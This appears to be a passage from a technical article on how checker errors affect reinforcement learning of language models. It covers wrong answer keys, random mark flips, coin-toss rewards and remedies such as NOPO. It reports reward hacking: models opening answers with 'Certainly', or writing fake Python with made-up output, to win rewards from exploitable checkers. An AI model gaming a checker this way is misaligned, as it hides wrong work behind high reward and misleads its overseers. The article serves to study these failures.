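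They then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, and removed every entry whose answer matched one. If GPT-5 Pro wrongly listed an answer as valid, they only lost a usable example. This step removed the 16.4% of entries whose answers were right or not reliably wrong, and left 12,769 problems. They found no errors in a final manual check of 100 judgements.

Training on the cleaned set of wrong answers gave accuracy 9.0 percentage points lower than training on correct answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two groups of competition problems. It was no better than rewarding the model only for using the required answer format. The average loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers in the key were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. A key of random numbers was worse still, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its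 accuracy before training.

Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes made by people. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions with matching database queries, and corrected the 372 that had errors. Five models were each 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Why a fixed wrong answer does more harm

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and the model answers 12 in 50% of samples, 15 in 30% and something else in 20%. A checker that makes independent errors at J = 0.6 will sometimes reward 15, but it rewards 12 more often. Over many samples the errors tend to cancel, and 12 becomes more likely.

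If the answer key says 15, the checker rejects every correct answer of 12 and accepts every wrong answer of 15. The false-negative rate is 100%, and the false-positive rate is 60% because 30 of every 50 wrong answers are 15. J is therefore −0.6, and each new sample reinforces the same mistake. If only one key in ten is wrong, the average J over the whole dataset may still be positive, even though J is negative on the questions with wrong keys.

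A wrong answer key has little effect if the model never gives the same wrong answer. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) makes this argument for speech recognition, where one model learns from another's transcripts. If none of the sampled transcripts repeats the other model's error, they all lose the same amount of reward, and subtracting the group average cancels that reduction. In a group of 16 samples, an answer with a 30% probability appears at least once 99.7% of the time, while one with a 0.1% probability appears 1.6% of the time.

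Zhu and Kang's wrong answer key was harmful in this respect because its answers came from the same model they then trained. In what they call a confirmation-bias loop, the model received 149% more reward during training on the wrong key than on the right one, and its answers became less varied.

Zhu and Kang found that random numbers do harm, although the same argument suggests they should do almost none. Rare matches may be part of the reason. A single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, which strongly reinforces a lucky guess, so the model may learn to guess.

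*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, attributes most of the apparent conflict to this difference in the kind of error. The review cites an experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the marks flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Flipping a question's marks rewards every wrong answer to it, which spreads the reward over many different mistakes instead of one.

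### Random errors are not always mild

The way random errors are grouped also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and redrew the errors each time a problem came up. When they flipped all the marks in a group together with probability p, every advantage in that group changed sign, so the average advantage was 1 − 2p times the clean one. The model's score, based mainly on the share of unit tests its programs passed, stayed within about one point of the score from clean training up to p = 0.2 and was 2.0 points lower at p = 0.3.

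Flipping each answer's mark separately at p = 0.1 gave a final score of 86.3%, compared with 88.3% when whole groups were flipped and 88.4% without flips. Only two runs used separate flips, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it has a plausible cause. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, they all get an advantage of zero, whether their marks are accurate or all flipped. Flipping a single mark gives one wrong answer an advantage of +2.65, and the effects of such errors cancel only over many groups.

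Some models are also more fragile than the equation implies. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of marks were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Another study trained models for a fixed number of passes through the data and penalized them for moving away from their original versions. Random flips lowered their scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

### Marks that follow a spurious feature

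The closest counterpart to grass behind a cow is a feature that the checker rewards even when the answer is wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested such checkers on long sums with decimals. One accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and then do mostly correct arithmetic. Soon every answer received full marks, so the reward no longer favoured right answers over wrong ones, and accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with clean rewards.

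Another checker accepted any answer containing "python". The model began to write imitation Python code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. The outcome depended mainly on how often the model already used the rewarded pattern and whether answers with that pattern tended to be right.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed training. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though it let through fewer wrong answers at first. Consistently rejecting certain correct answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected all answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

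Rising reward can hide a fall in accuracy. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of answers at first and 60% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 10% to 30%. Reward has risen, but the share of right answers has fallen from 45% to 42%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the general condition for this and proves that the training record alone cannot show whether it is happening. A checker that always accepts certain wrong answers produces the same marks as it would if those answers were right, so finding the errors requires an independent check of correctness.

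### Coin-toss marks can raise accuracy

At J = 0, the rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet some models trained on them improve. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Most of the gain disappeared on newer problems, and other model families improved little or got worse.

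*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that such training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. If so, the training would be moving the model in a spurious direction.

Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also trained an earlier and a later version of OLMo-2, an open model, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the training answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. They suggest that random updates can bring out abilities a model already has but doesn't reliably use. Results varied widely between runs, so an improvement after training with noisy rewards does not by itself show that the rewards were informative.

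### Correcting the marks, or trusting only rejections

Rewards can be corrected for known error rates, as supervised losses can, and such corrections have worked against random errors. Zhu and Kang tested one on answer keys that were half wrong and gave it the true error rates, but it did no better than plain GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, rechecking the answers is the only remedy that has worked for wrong keys. Egashira and colleagues found that using an accurate checker at one step in ten overcame most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at one step in two.

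A different approach uses only the marks that are likely to be right. A program that fails a sound test is faulty, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often this happened before training. On the TACO coding problems, the public tests caught 87.9% of the wrong programs written by Qwen3-4B and rejected no correct ones, so J was 0.88. Even so, 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong, because correct programs were rare.

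Their method, NOPO, never directly reinforces an accepted answer. It makes rejected answers less likely, with a force proportional to

(accepted share of the group) × 2r^β/(1 + r^β)

r is the rejected answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a setting. At β = 1, the second factor falls from 1 to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, so an answer that the model has already learned to avoid has little influence. The first factor stops learning when the checker rejects every answer in a group, because the model would then have no accepted answer to move towards.

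Xu and colleagues compared the methods by how often at least one of several attempts was right. With 16 attempts, Qwen3-4B averaged 52.9% over five benchmarks after training with NOPO, 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. NOPO's advantage grew with more attempts. With 512 attempts per problem on CodeContests, a programming benchmark, NOPO reached 67.0% and GRPO reached 48.5%, which was below the original model's 51.1%.

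With a single attempt, GRPO did better instead, solving 37.2% of CodeContests problems to NOPO's 26.9%. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, GRPO solved 29.4%, while NOPO's 25.3% was slightly below the original model's 26.0%. Avoiding unreliable positive rewards preserved more of the model's ability to find a correct solution over repeated attempts, but it did much less to make the first attempt correct.

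The evidence on all these methods comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion weights. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random errors, fixed wrong answers and exploitable checkers at once.
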